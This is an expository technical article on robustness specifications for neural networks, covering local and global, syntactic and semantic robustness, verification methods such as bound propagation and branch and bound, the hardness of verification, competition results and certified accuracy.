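# Robustness specifications for machine learning: local and global, syntactic and semantic

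## What a robustness specification is and how the kinds are sorted

A robustness specification is a mathematically exact statement of which changes to a machine-learning model's input must leave its output essentially unchanged. Researchers write these specifications mostly for neural networks, and mostly for use with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a model meets a specification or to find an input that violates it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) traces the interest in robustness to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, who showed that changes to an image too faint for a person to notice can change the answer of even a very accurate network.

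A classifier might receive a camera image of a road sign and return one label, such as "stop" or "yield". An engineer who calls this classifier "robust" could be making any of four promises.

| | Local: one given input | Global: every input in a stated domain |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic: similar raw data | Take this one photograph of a stop sign. Make each pixel lighter or darker by at most 1% of the brightness range, in any pattern, and the label stays "stop". | Take any two images whose pixels differ by at most 1% of the brightness range. The classifier gives them similar answers. |
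| Semantic: similar things depicted | Take this one scene, a stop sign at a crossing at noon. Turn the sign by up to ten degrees or dim the light a little, and the label stays "stop". | Take any two scenes that differ only by a small turn of the sign or a small change of light. The classifier gives their images similar answers. |

Neither row of the table implies the other. Turning a sign by ten degrees hardly alters the scene, but it swaps red pixels for white ones along every edge, which changes those pixels by far more than 1%. A proof about faint pixel changes therefore doesn't cover the turned sign, though it does cover many speckle patterns that no camera or weather would produce. The phrase "similar answers" in the right-hand column is deliberately loose. If it meant "the same label", no classifier that uses two labels could satisfy the specification, because somewhere two nearly identical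 images lie on opposite sides of the boundary between the classes.

A classifier that answers "stop" to every image satisfies all four specifications, so robustness is no substitute for accuracy. Its appeal is that people can state it mathematically. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of an animal classifier. It is correct if it recognises dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but stating mathematically which pictures show a dog is enormously hard, and anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) gives much the same reason for the field's concentration on local robustness. For images and text, a full description of the right behaviour is often impossible, while local robustness is still well defined.

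### Networks as functions and distances between inputs

A trained network is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. The network computes f in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

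Bollig gives a network with three ReLU neurons that computes the larger of two numbers exactly, using the fact that max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. The complete specification for this task is that the output must equal the maximum. Bollig then keeps the layout but changes the weights, and the resulting network returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for the inputs 4 and 9. These outputs are close to the maximum but wrong, and a single run is enough to show that the network violates the specification. Image classifiers have no comparable specification against which to check their outputs.

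In a classifier each output is a score for one class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. A final step called softmax commonly turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The highest class probability, here 0.67, is the classifier's confidence. (It is only a number that the network computes. Nothing guarantees that answers given with confidence 0.67 are right 67% of the time.)

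Saying that two inputs x and x′ are close requires a measure of distance. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change that is smaller than another under one measure can be larger under the other. Brightening all 784 pixels of a dark image by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning a single pixel from black (0) to white (1) gives a distance of 1 under both measures. Brightening the whole image is therefore the smaller change under L∞ but the larger one under L2.

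A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε of a given input, under a chosen measure of distance. It is round under L2 and a cube under L∞, because L∞ lets each pixel change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give a practical reason for the popularity of L∞ and of L1, the sum of the absolute changes. Both lead to linear constraints, which solvers handle well. This convenience has no bearing on whether the cube contains the changes that a camera will encounter.

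### Proofs, counterexamples and undecided cases

Formal verification, the wider field to which this work belongs, starts from a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property that the system must have in that environment. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) calls these S, E and Φ. For an automatic braking system, S would include the car and its controller, E would include the road and the other traffic, and Φ might be a minimum distance from every obstacle. A robustness check on a network alone is much smaller. The system is f, the environment is a set of allowed inputs, and the property is a set of allowed outputs. Liu and colleagues put the verification question in this form, asking whether every input in the first set leads to an output in the second. For the photograph of the stop sign, the allowed inputs are a norm ball around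 the photograph, and the allowed outputs are those in which "stop" has the highest score.

Testing can't prove that the answer to such a question is yes, because a norm ball contains far more images than anyone could try. A verifier analyzes the whole set at once and either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input, or a pair of inputs, on which the model violates the specification), or returns "unknown".

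The scoring in the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) shows how the field values these outcomes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical task, which consists of a classifier for handwritten digits, one image, a threshold ε and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. When tools disagree, the organisers usually have no independent way of knowing which is right. They therefore run the counterexample from the tool that claims a violation through the network to see whether the output breaks the property, a check that isn't possible for a claimed proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen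 and colleagues, 2026) reports on the next edition, held in Lisbon.

A verifier is sound if its proofs are always correct. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Many verifiers are sound but incomplete. For example, suppose a toy network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x). The score of "stop" exceeds that of its rival by h₁ − h₂, and the specification requires this lead to stay above 0.25. The lead is always exactly 1, so the specification holds. But a verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron finds that h₁ lies between 1 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1. It can conclude only that the lead is at least 0, because the ranges don't capture that h₁ and h₂ rise together. No counterexample exists either, so the verifier reports "unknown".

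We can now cut the input range in half. For x up to 0.5, h₁ is at least 1 and h₂ is at most 0.5. For x from 0.5 upwards, h₁ is at least 1.5 and h₂ is at most 1. The lead is at least 0.5 in both halves, which completes the proof. This method of splitting and bounding is called branch and bound, and several complete verifiers use it. It can be slow, since a hard problem can need an enormous number of pieces.

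Authors define "sound" and "complete" differently. Liu and colleagues apply soundness only to proofs, so a verifier that raises a false alarm is incomplete but can still be sound. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine, so a false alarm would make the verifier unsound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines completeness as recognising every true property as true. These differences matter little when a verifier is described as "sound and complete", but the meaning of "sound" alone depends on which definition a paper uses.

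A correct proof about a network may not hold for the network as it actually runs. Deployed networks compute in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, while many verifiers treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that such verifiers are therefore not sound for the deployed network. VNN-LIB is the standard language for posing questions to verifiers, and in the new version users must declare the numbers "real" to authorise this shortcut. The declaration records that someone accepted the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

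### One run or two

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper by Sanjit Seshia of the University of California, Berkeley, and eight co-authors, surveyed the properties that people had been trying to verify in neural networks. Work on verification was growing fast, but little had been published on which properties ought to be verified. The paper sorts the properties both by what they mean and by how many runs of the system one has to examine to see a violation.

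The sorting by runs draws on older work in computer security. A trace is the record of one run of a system. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, so a single run is enough to show any violation. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced a wider notion because some security policies are not trace properties. For instance, detecting whether a program leaks a secret may require comparing its behaviour on two different secrets. A hyperproperty is a set of trace properties, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all the system's possible runs taken together. When two runs always suffice to show a violation, the hyperproperty is a 2-safety property.

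For a feed-forward network, in which data pass once from input to output, *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) defines the trace as the values entering and leaving every layer. For robustness, usually only the network's input and final output matter. Suppose the road-sign classifier labels one image "stop" and another, nearly identical image "yield". This violates global robustness, but the violation can be seen only by comparing the two runs. Local robustness compares altered copies with a photograph that is fixed in advance. The photograph's label is therefore a constant, computed once, and each altered copy can be checked against it separately. Hence Seshia and his co-authors class robustness for a fixed input as a trace property and robustness for all inputs as a hyperproperty, more exactly a 2-safety property.

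A hyperproperty has to compare the classifier's outputs on different inputs, and covering all inputs is not enough. For example, *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* lists the requirement that the classifier's confidence be at least some threshold on every possible input as an ordinary trace property, since one unconfident answer refutes it. The distinction applies in the same way to syntactic and semantic robustness. A requirement about one fixed photograph or scene is a trace property, while a requirement about all pairs of images or scenes is a 2-safety property.

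Seshia and colleagues remark that 2-safety properties are in theory not much harder to verify than ordinary ones, but tools were slower to support them. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumes one network with one input and one output, so a property of pairs of inputs could be stated only by merging two copies of the network into a single file. Roy and colleagues added a way to declare that two networks in a query are the same, and they list global robustness among its uses.

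### Where "local vs. global, syntactic vs. semantic" comes from

The 2018 survey also sorts specifications by meaning, under eleven headings. These include robustness, monotonicity (a higher income should never hurt a loan application, all else being equal), fairness, coverage criteria for testing, and semantic invariance, which requires identical outputs for inputs treated as equivalent, such as images in which the same car is shifted or enlarged.

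The word "semantic" has two meanings here. The survey's title for the whole list is "Semantic Classification", where "semantic" refers to the meaning of the property. In "semantic robustness", it refers to the meaning of the input, that is, what an image depicts. Robustness to pixel noise is therefore part of the semantic classification, even though it is the syntactic kind. Seshia and his co-authors introduce semantic robustness outside the robustness heading, at the very end of the list, where they discuss how to connect requirements on a network with requirements on the system around it. They define it only in its global form, for all pairs of scene descriptions and the images that a renderer makes from them. Holding one of the two scenes fixed gives the local form.

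Three years later, in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, a talk at a workshop on hyperproperties, Seshia (2021) classified properties along four dimensions: whether they concern the whole system or one component, whether they are trace properties or hyperproperties, whether they are Boolean (yes or no) or quantitative (a number), and what purpose they serve. His example of a quantitative property is the reward of a controller that balances a pole on a cart and collects one point for each step the pole stays upright. A requirement that a car keep its distance from obstacles is a Boolean property of the whole system. The stop-sign photograph with its norm ball gives a Boolean trace property of a component.

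Robustness can also be expressed quantitatively, as the size of the smallest change that flips the label. Comparing that size with ε answers the Boolean question of whether any change within ε flips the label.

Under the heading of purpose, Seshia's list of specifications for components begins with "Robustness: local vs. global, syntactic vs. semantic". Monotonicity, fairness, coverage and semantic invariance follow as separate entries. To explain why the second distinction is needed, the talk shows a picture that a network labels "street sign" until a small alteration changes the label to "bird house". Seshia asks whether such an alteration can occur in the real environment, and how to treat large pixel changes that produce an equivalent picture. Both questions are objections to pixel distance as a measure of similarity, since it admits changes that may never happen and leaves out common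 ones. He also asks how the mistake affects the system that contains the network, which can't be determined from the network alone.

The entries under purpose overlap, and the 2018 survey describes its categories as "not strict partitions". Individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar decisions, has the same logical form as global robustness but a different measure of similarity. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) treats individual fairness as an instance of global robustness, which explains why fairness verifiers can reuse robustness methods. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) likewise fits monotonicity, two notions of global robustness and a form of fairness into one formal template. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) notes that definitions of this kind are called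 semantic robustness, adversarial robustness or individual fairness depending on the application. A property's purpose explains why someone wants it, but what a verifier has to do depends on the property's logical form and measure of similarity. For robustness, the local/global and syntactic/semantic distinctions roughly supply these.

Cordeiro and colleagues instead divide the properties of networks into three categories. Geometric properties depend on the position of data points, not their meaning, and local robustness is the main example. Hyperproperties, in their account, require guarantees for any input and include global robustness. Domain-specific properties depend on what the data mean. Their example is ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. It receives five measurements, such as the distance to an intruding aircraft and the angles between the two, and returns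 one of five advisories. One required property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

This division works well for ACAS Xu because the raw inputs are already meaningful quantities. An engineer can write "straight ahead" as an interval of angles and give it to a verifier. But for images, no interval of pixel values corresponds to "the same sign, turned by ten degrees". The three categories also overlap, because one is based on geometry, one on the number of inputs and one on meaning. A requirement that similar scenes always get similar outputs is therefore both a hyperproperty and a domain-specific property. Seshia's pair of distinctions separates the number of inputs from the measure of similarity, so the same requirement belongs only in the bottom right cell of the table.

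## Local robustness: a promise about one input

A classifier is locally robust at an input x₀ if it gives the same label to every allowed input close to x₀. The photograph of the stop sign is one such x₀. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, state the condition for a fixed distance, here called ε:

for every input x, if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then x and x₀ receive the same label.

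This is the decision form of the question, which has a yes-or-no answer. In the optimisation form, ε is not fixed, and the goal is to find the smallest change that alters the label. As Katz and colleagues note, a yes-or-no verifier can still approximate the smallest change by binary search, each time testing a value of ε between the largest one proved and the smallest one refuted.

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is small enough to check by hand:

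f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The class is "positive" when f exceeds 1 and "negative" otherwise. With ε = 0.1 under L∞, each coordinate can move by up to 0.1 independently of the other. Since ReLU never lowers a number, f is at least (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, so the label can be negative only if x₁ ≤ 0.5.

At the point (0.8, 0.3) the output is 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6, and x₁ has to fall by 0.3 before the label changes, so the network is robust there. At (0.55, 0.3) the output is 1.1, so the label is also positive, but lowering x₁ by 0.1 gives the counterexample (0.45, 0.3), where the output is 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.9. A binary search at (0.55, 0.3) would refute ε = 0.1 and then ε = 0.05, because the output can then be exactly 1, which doesn't exceed the threshold of 1. It would next prove 0.025 and 0.0375, and continue toward 0.05.

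### Which changes, how far, and what counts as failure

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) defines local robustness as the absence of failure. A model fails at x if some input x* meets three constraints. The admissibility constraint requires x* to belong to a set of allowed inputs. The distance constraint requires x* to be within α of x. The target behaviour constraint requires the model's behaviour at x* to differ by at least β, using the specification's measure of difference. The model is locally robust at x if no such x* exists. Minimising α gives the optimisation form above, while maximising β for a fixed α gives the worst damage that a change of up to size α can do.

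Whether a network is robust at an input can depend on which nearby inputs are admissible, as well as on the distance allowed. Suppose x₁ in the small network comes from a sensor that never reads below 0.52. Then (0.45, 0.3) is still within 0.1 of (0.55, 0.3), but it can't occur, and the network is robust at (0.55, 0.3) because 2 × 0.52 = 1.04. For images, the usual admissibility constraint is only that every pixel stays between black and white. Dreossi and colleagues point out that the same definition can cover changes of lighting or rotation, with a narrower set of allowed inputs or a different distance.

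The third constraint depends on the attacker's goal. In a targeted attack, the attacker needs the model to output one particular wrong label, and in a non-targeted attack any wrong label will do. A proof of robustness has to rule out every wrong label. For a road-sign classifier with 43 classes, the verifier must show that nowhere in the norm ball does any of the other 42 classes score higher than the class predicted for the original input.

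The same scheme covers attacks, which look for x* without trying to prove that none exists. Dreossi and colleagues include a well-known 2014 attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, which computes how the model's error grows as each coordinate changes and then moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the error. At (0.55, 0.3) the output is 2x₁, so only x₁ affects it, and one step reaches the counterexample (0.45, 0.3). At (0.8, 0.3) the step leads to (0.7, 0.3), where the output is 1.4 and the label is unchanged. On a larger network, a failed attack like this would leave open whether a counterexample exists.

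### Same label, right label, similar output

The definition by Katz and colleagues compares the label at x with the label at x₀, but doesn't require the label at x₀ to be correct. If the true class of (0.8, 0.3) were "negative", the network would still be robust there, even though its label would be wrong. A stricter specification requires the correct label throughout the norm ball. Since x₀ lies in the ball, this amounts to local robustness plus a correct label at x₀. Someone must also supply the correct label, which is possible for a test image but not for an image that arrives while the system is running.

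Katz and colleagues prefer a third version, which limits how much the score of each class may change within the norm ball, whether or not the label changes. Their reason is that a point near the boundary between two classes shouldn't count as a defect merely because a tiny step crosses the boundary. In the small network, changing the input by up to the allowed 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2 at both (0.8, 0.3) and (0.55, 0.3). A specification that allows output changes of up to 0.25 therefore holds at both points, although the label flips at one of them. This version doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same, and the label may be the only thing the rest of the system receives.

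They tested this version on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which has 300 ReLU neurons, at five arbitrary inputs and a radius of 0.018. The network was robust at three of the five points with a tolerance of 0.01 on the scores, and at all five with a tolerance of 0.03. Most of the proofs took between 7 and 25 minutes on one machine, but the proof for the first point at tolerance 0.03 took more than ten hours (38,161 seconds). The input dimension and radius were the same for every proof, so these alone don't determine how long a proof takes.

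### Bounds, zonotopes and splitting

Bound propagation computes bounds for the whole norm ball, layer by layer. The simplest version keeps an interval for each neuron, as in the earlier example with h₁ and h₂. Around (0.8, 0.3), x₁ lies in [0.7, 0.9] and x₂ in [0.2, 0.4], so their sum lies in [0.9, 1.3] and their difference in [0.3, 0.7]. Both intervals are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and the output lies in [1.2, 2.0]. The true range is [1.4, 1.8], but the looser interval still proves robustness because its lower end exceeds 1.

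At (0.65, 0.3), the same calculation gives [0.9, 1.7], which includes values on both sides of 1, so the verifier can't determine whether the network is robust there. It is robust, because x₁ is always at least 0.55 and f is therefore at least 1.1. The calculation gets the lower bound of 0.9 by assuming x₂ = 0.2 in the sum and x₂ = 0.4 in the difference, which can't both be true.

A zonotope keeps track of such dependencies. It expresses every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that range between −1 and 1. Around (0.65, 0.3), write x₁ = 0.65 + 0.1a and x₂ = 0.3 + 0.1b. The neurons become

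x₁ + x₂ = 0.95 + 0.1a + 0.1b

x₁ − x₂ = 0.35 + 0.1a − 0.1b

and the output is their sum, 1.3 + 0.2a. The unknown b has cancelled, and the range is [1.1, 1.5], which is exact. Intervals could reach a proof too, but only after cutting the range of x₂ into three slices (with two, the lower end is exactly 1, which isn't quite enough).

Zonotopes lose precision where ReLU bends, at zero. Around (0.61, 0.51), the difference d = x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.3, so the second neuron is unstable, meaning it is off for some inputs in the ball and on for others. No single linear formula describes ReLU(d) over this range, so the zonotope encloses it in a slanted strip between 0.75d and 0.75d + 0.075. The output is then at least x₁ + x₂ + 0.75(x₁ − x₂) = 1.75x₁ + 0.25x₂. At the lowest corner of the ball, (0.51, 0.41), this bound is 0.995. That is 0.005 too low for the verifier to complete the proof, although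 the true minimum is 1.02.

Branch and bound can now split on whether the neuron is on or off instead of on the input range. If the neuron is on, f is 2x₁, which is at least 1.02. If it is off, f is x₁ + x₂ and x₂ ≥ x₁, so both coordinates are at least 0.51 and f is again at least 1.02. The verifier has to use the condition x₂ ≥ x₁ in the second case, because the box alone allows x₂ = 0.41, which would lower the bound to 0.92.

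The proof can also succeed without a split. ReLU(d) is at least αd for every slope α between 0 and 1, and the zonotope uses 0.75 only because the two sides of its strip have to be parallel. Linear bound propagation doesn't have this restriction, so it can use slope 1, which makes the lower bound on the output 2x₁ and completes the proof. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition, tunes its bounds by gradient ascent, then splits on whatever remains undecided and adds the conditions of each split to the bounds. Kaulen and colleagues describe other entrants that combine the same techniques differently. CORA propagates zonotopes and splits on both inputs and neurons, while PyRAT splits on inputs in small problems and on neurons in larger ones.

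### Why the worst case is hard

Once a verifier has fixed every unstable neuron as on or off, the network is linear and the remaining problem is easy. But n unstable neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. An earlier paper by Katz and colleagues, *Reluplex* (2017), addresses this by extending a standard solver for linear constraints so that it puts off splitting into cases for as long as possible. The solver first derives bounds from the linear part of the problem, and these often show that a neuron is always on or always off within the norm ball. A small ball helps because fewer neurons can change state inside it. Around (0.8, 0.3) neither neuron is unstable, so there is one case to consider instead of four.

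Researchers don't expect to find a verification algorithm that is fast on every network. Bollig proves that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks when linear constraints describe both the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs. Checking a proposed counterexample is fast, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which decades of research have found no fast method. Proving that no counterexample exists is coNP-complete.

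The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network, and rearranging it slightly gives a local robustness question. The puzzle is to make a set of clauses, such as "A or B or C", all true at once. Each letter becomes a network input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause above adds a penalty of ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 when all three letters are false and 0 as soon as one is true. Each input a also adds a penalty of 0.5 − ReLU(a − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − a), which is 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between. The network outputs the sum of these penalties, and the class is "positive" when the sum exceeds 0. The class is positive at the point where every input is 0.5. Within an L∞ distance of 0.5 from that point, the class can change only at a solution of the puzzle, so the network is robust there exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

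*Reluplex* is the usual reference for the hardness result, but *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) found and repaired flaws in the original proof and identified the number of ReLU neurons as the source of the hardness. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) showed that the problem is still hard with one hidden layer and one output, so the difficulty doesn't come from depth. Without any ReLU neurons, the problem reduces to linear programming and takes only polynomial time. A small ε doesn't help in the worst case, because larger weights in the first layer can encode the same problem in a smaller ball.

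All of this concerns the hardest possible networks. A trained network at a particular photograph may be much easier, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much.

### What verifiers managed in 2025

The benchmarks in the 2025 competition, each a set of related questions, give a picture of practice. There were 25, with 16 in a regular track and 9 in an extended one. By their descriptions, ten consist of local robustness questions in the broad sense that an answer must stay the same under a set of allowed changes to one given image or sentence. Six of these ten are in the regular track. At least one other benchmark, on predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts, mixes local robustness with other properties. The rest cover subjects such as database indexes, power grids and controller stability. Five of the ten illustrate the sizes involved.

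| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Numbers in one input | Track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | Regular |
| ViT | Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Extended |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying images, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Regular |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying images, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Regular |
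| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | about 150,000 | Extended |

In the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. NeuralSAT solved 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092. These totals cover all properties, not just local robustness. They exclude VGGNet16, a network with 138 million parameters that the organisers also posed, so they don't show that any tool can handle a network of that size. Small networks account for much of the count. The safeNLP benchmark alone contributes 1,080 instances about two networks, each with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons.

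The totals also don't measure how robust ordinary networks are, because the people who propose benchmarks choose difficult questions. For CIFAR-100 they discarded every image that a basic form of bound propagation could already prove robust and kept about 18% with known adversarial examples. For ViT they also discarded most images at which an attack succeeded. The competition does show how quickly the tools have improved on some older problems. The first ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas the organisers now allow 116 seconds for each.

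One entrant, SobolBox, shows why the difference between searching and proving matters. It samples inputs, refines the most extreme ones, and may report that a property holds when it finds no violation, an answer labelled "high-confidence but unsound" in its own description. It gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with five for NeuralSAT and none for α,β-CROWN. Because rounding made some counterexamples valid on one machine and invalid on another, the organisers then rescored the results, accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to a millionth. Under that rule, SobolBox had 437 such answers.

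### From one input to a test set

Developers rarely care about only one image, so they usually run the verifier on every image in a test set and report the certified accuracy. This is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that the label holds throughout the norm ball. Suppose a network labels 95 of 100 test images correctly, and the verifier proves robustness for 60 of those 95, finds counterexamples for 25 and runs out of time on 10. The certified accuracy is 60%, but the share of images on which the network is both correct and robust could be anywhere from 60% to 70%. A low certified accuracy can therefore result from a fragile network or a weak verifier.

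For the 60 images the result is a proof. For any other image it proves nothing, and a new image will hardly ever fall inside one of the norm balls already checked. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the L∞ distances between the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The two closest images are 0.33 apart. Balls of radius 0.1 around all of the test images wouldn't even touch one another, let alone cover the digits that people will write next year. (This is one reason for asking about pairs of inputs across a whole domain.)

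Certified accuracy can still serve as a statistical estimate. If the test images are a random sample of the images that the network will receive, and the verifier finds proofs for 60 out of 100, it would probably succeed on roughly 50% to 70% of future images. The estimate no longer applies if the camera or the weather changes. A user who needs a guarantee for a particular new image has to run the verifier on that image. A successful proof shows that the network would give the same label to any original image within ε of the received one, but not that the label is correct.

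Verifying every input in a large test set can take a long time, so Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen propose BaVerLy, a sound and complete verifier that handles several norm balls together. It follows each ball separately through the first layers and merges them at an intermediate layer, where images of the same class tend to be more alike than at the input. Merging them at the input would work badly, because a region containing two different handwritten sevens also contains many images that resemble neither.

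In the small network, for example, the two neurons lie in [0.9, 1.3] and [0.3, 0.7] around (0.8, 0.3), and in [0.8, 1.2] and [0.6, 1.0] around (0.9, 0.1). The ranges [0.8, 1.3] and [0.3, 1.0] cover both cases. Over these ranges the output is at least 1.1, so a single calculation proves both points robust.

If a joint proof fails, BaVerLy picks the ball most likely to be at fault, checks it alone, and continues with the rest. It groups inputs by which neurons they switch on and learns during the run how large the groups should be. On networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), it was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking inputs one by one, and at best 4.1 times as fast, which cut one analysis from 24 hours to 6. The result is still a list of separate local proofs. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen say that such a list guarantees nothing about unseen inputs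 and recommend it mainly for comparing networks.

### The training seed

Even comparisons between networks can mislead. A number called the seed determines a network's initial random weights and other random choices in training. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten copies of a four-layer image classifier on MNIST, changing only the seed and stopping each copy once it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set. They did the same for detecting frost in NASA images of the surface of Mars, with an accuracy threshold of 84%. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test inputs for each copy, at several values of ε and with a limit of five minutes per input.

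| Data | ε (L∞) | Mean share proved | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracy of the ten MNIST copies varied by only 0.057 points, so a developer could not have detected the spread in robustness from ordinary test results. Le and Cao compare that spread with the improvements reported in 11 papers on methods for improving certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, a difference that could arise by chance between two networks, and none of the papers reported a confidence interval.

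The share of inputs proved robust is not quite certified accuracy, because the proofs concern the predicted label rather than the correct one. That hardly matters at 99.4% accuracy, but at 84% some of the Mars proofs may be for wrong predictions. The values of ε lie where the results change fastest. Between 0.006 and 0.008 the mean on MNIST falls by 59 points, so a slight difference between two copies produces a large difference in the number of inputs proved robust. Inputs on which the verifier timed out also count as failures, so some copies may be harder to verify rather than less robust. The ten copies had ordinary training, while the 11 papers study ways of making networks more robust or easier to certify, whose results may vary less. The study is good evidence that a single training run is not enough to rank two methods, but it doesn't show that any particular one of the 11 improvements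 was an accident.

A proof about a finished network still holds, whatever seed produced it. But Le and Cao object that training many copies and keeping the one with the most proofs amounts to tuning the seed on the test set. To check whether a copy with many proofs on some inputs also has many on others, they split the 100 inputs into halves and compared the number of proofs in each. On MNIST, the two numbers had a correlation of at least 0.966. On the Mars images, it ranged from 0.311 to 0.834 depending on ε. The weaker correlation on the Mars images may partly reflect the small sample, because with 50 inputs in each half, chance alone can shift a copy's share of proofs by several percentage points, about as much as most of the Mars copies differ from one another. Either way, a developer who selects a network by its number of proofs needs fresh inputs to find out how robust it is.

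## Global robustness: why the obvious definition fails and what replaces it

A list of local proofs covers only the norm balls on the list. The obvious way to cover a whole input domain D is to demand the same thing of every pair of inputs in it:

for all x and x′ in D, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then x and x′ receive the same label.

Seshia and colleagues give two versions, this one and another that requires only "similar" outputs for close inputs. The version with labels doesn't work because it forces a network to give every input the same answer, as *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* points out.

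### Why only a constant classifier satisfies it

Suppose ε is 0.01 under L∞, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a photograph of a stop sign fades into one of a yield sign in 100 equal steps. No pixel changes by more than 1 in total, so none changes by more than 0.01 in a single step. The definition therefore requires each pair of neighbouring frames to get the same label. If the first frame is labelled "stop", every later frame must be too, including the photograph of the yield sign.

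The general proof works the same way. Let a and b be any two inputs in a box-shaped domain, at a distance L from each other. Choose a whole number n that is at least L/ε, and mark the points

pᵢ = a + (i/n)(b − a), for i = 0, 1, …, n.

All of these points lie in the box, and neighbouring points are L/n apart, which is at most ε. So p₀ has the same label as p₁, which has the same label as p₂, and so on up to b. Since a and b could be any two inputs, the classifier gives every input the same label. This holds for any positive ε, because a smaller ε only requires more points.

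The proof works for any connected domain, not just a box. If chains from a couldn't reach every input, the inputs they reach would all lie more than ε away from the rest, and a connected domain has no such gap. The proof also assumes nothing about neural networks, so even a perfect classifier would fail the definition.

The definition also fails for stored images, whose domain isn't strictly connected because they usually have only 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart. With ε = 0.01, a chain can still change each pixel by one or two levels at a time. If ε is below 0.004, no two different images are close enough to compare, so every classifier passes.

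### Domains with gaps between the classes

The chain exists only if D includes the faded frames in the middle. Suppose D contains only real photographs of stop signs and yield signs, and every photograph of one kind is more than ε from every photograph of the other. Then no chain connects the two classes, and an accurate classifier satisfies the definition.

Categorical features create such gaps automatically. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* describes two earlier fairness verifiers, one by Khedr and Shoukry and one by Biswas and Rajan, that split the domain by these features. People in different categories never count as close, so the network may treat them differently. Within a category, any change of label still counts as a violation, and the chain argument applies again if the other features vary continuously. The approach can't handle a classifier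 whose label depends only on continuous inputs, which is the normal case for robustness.

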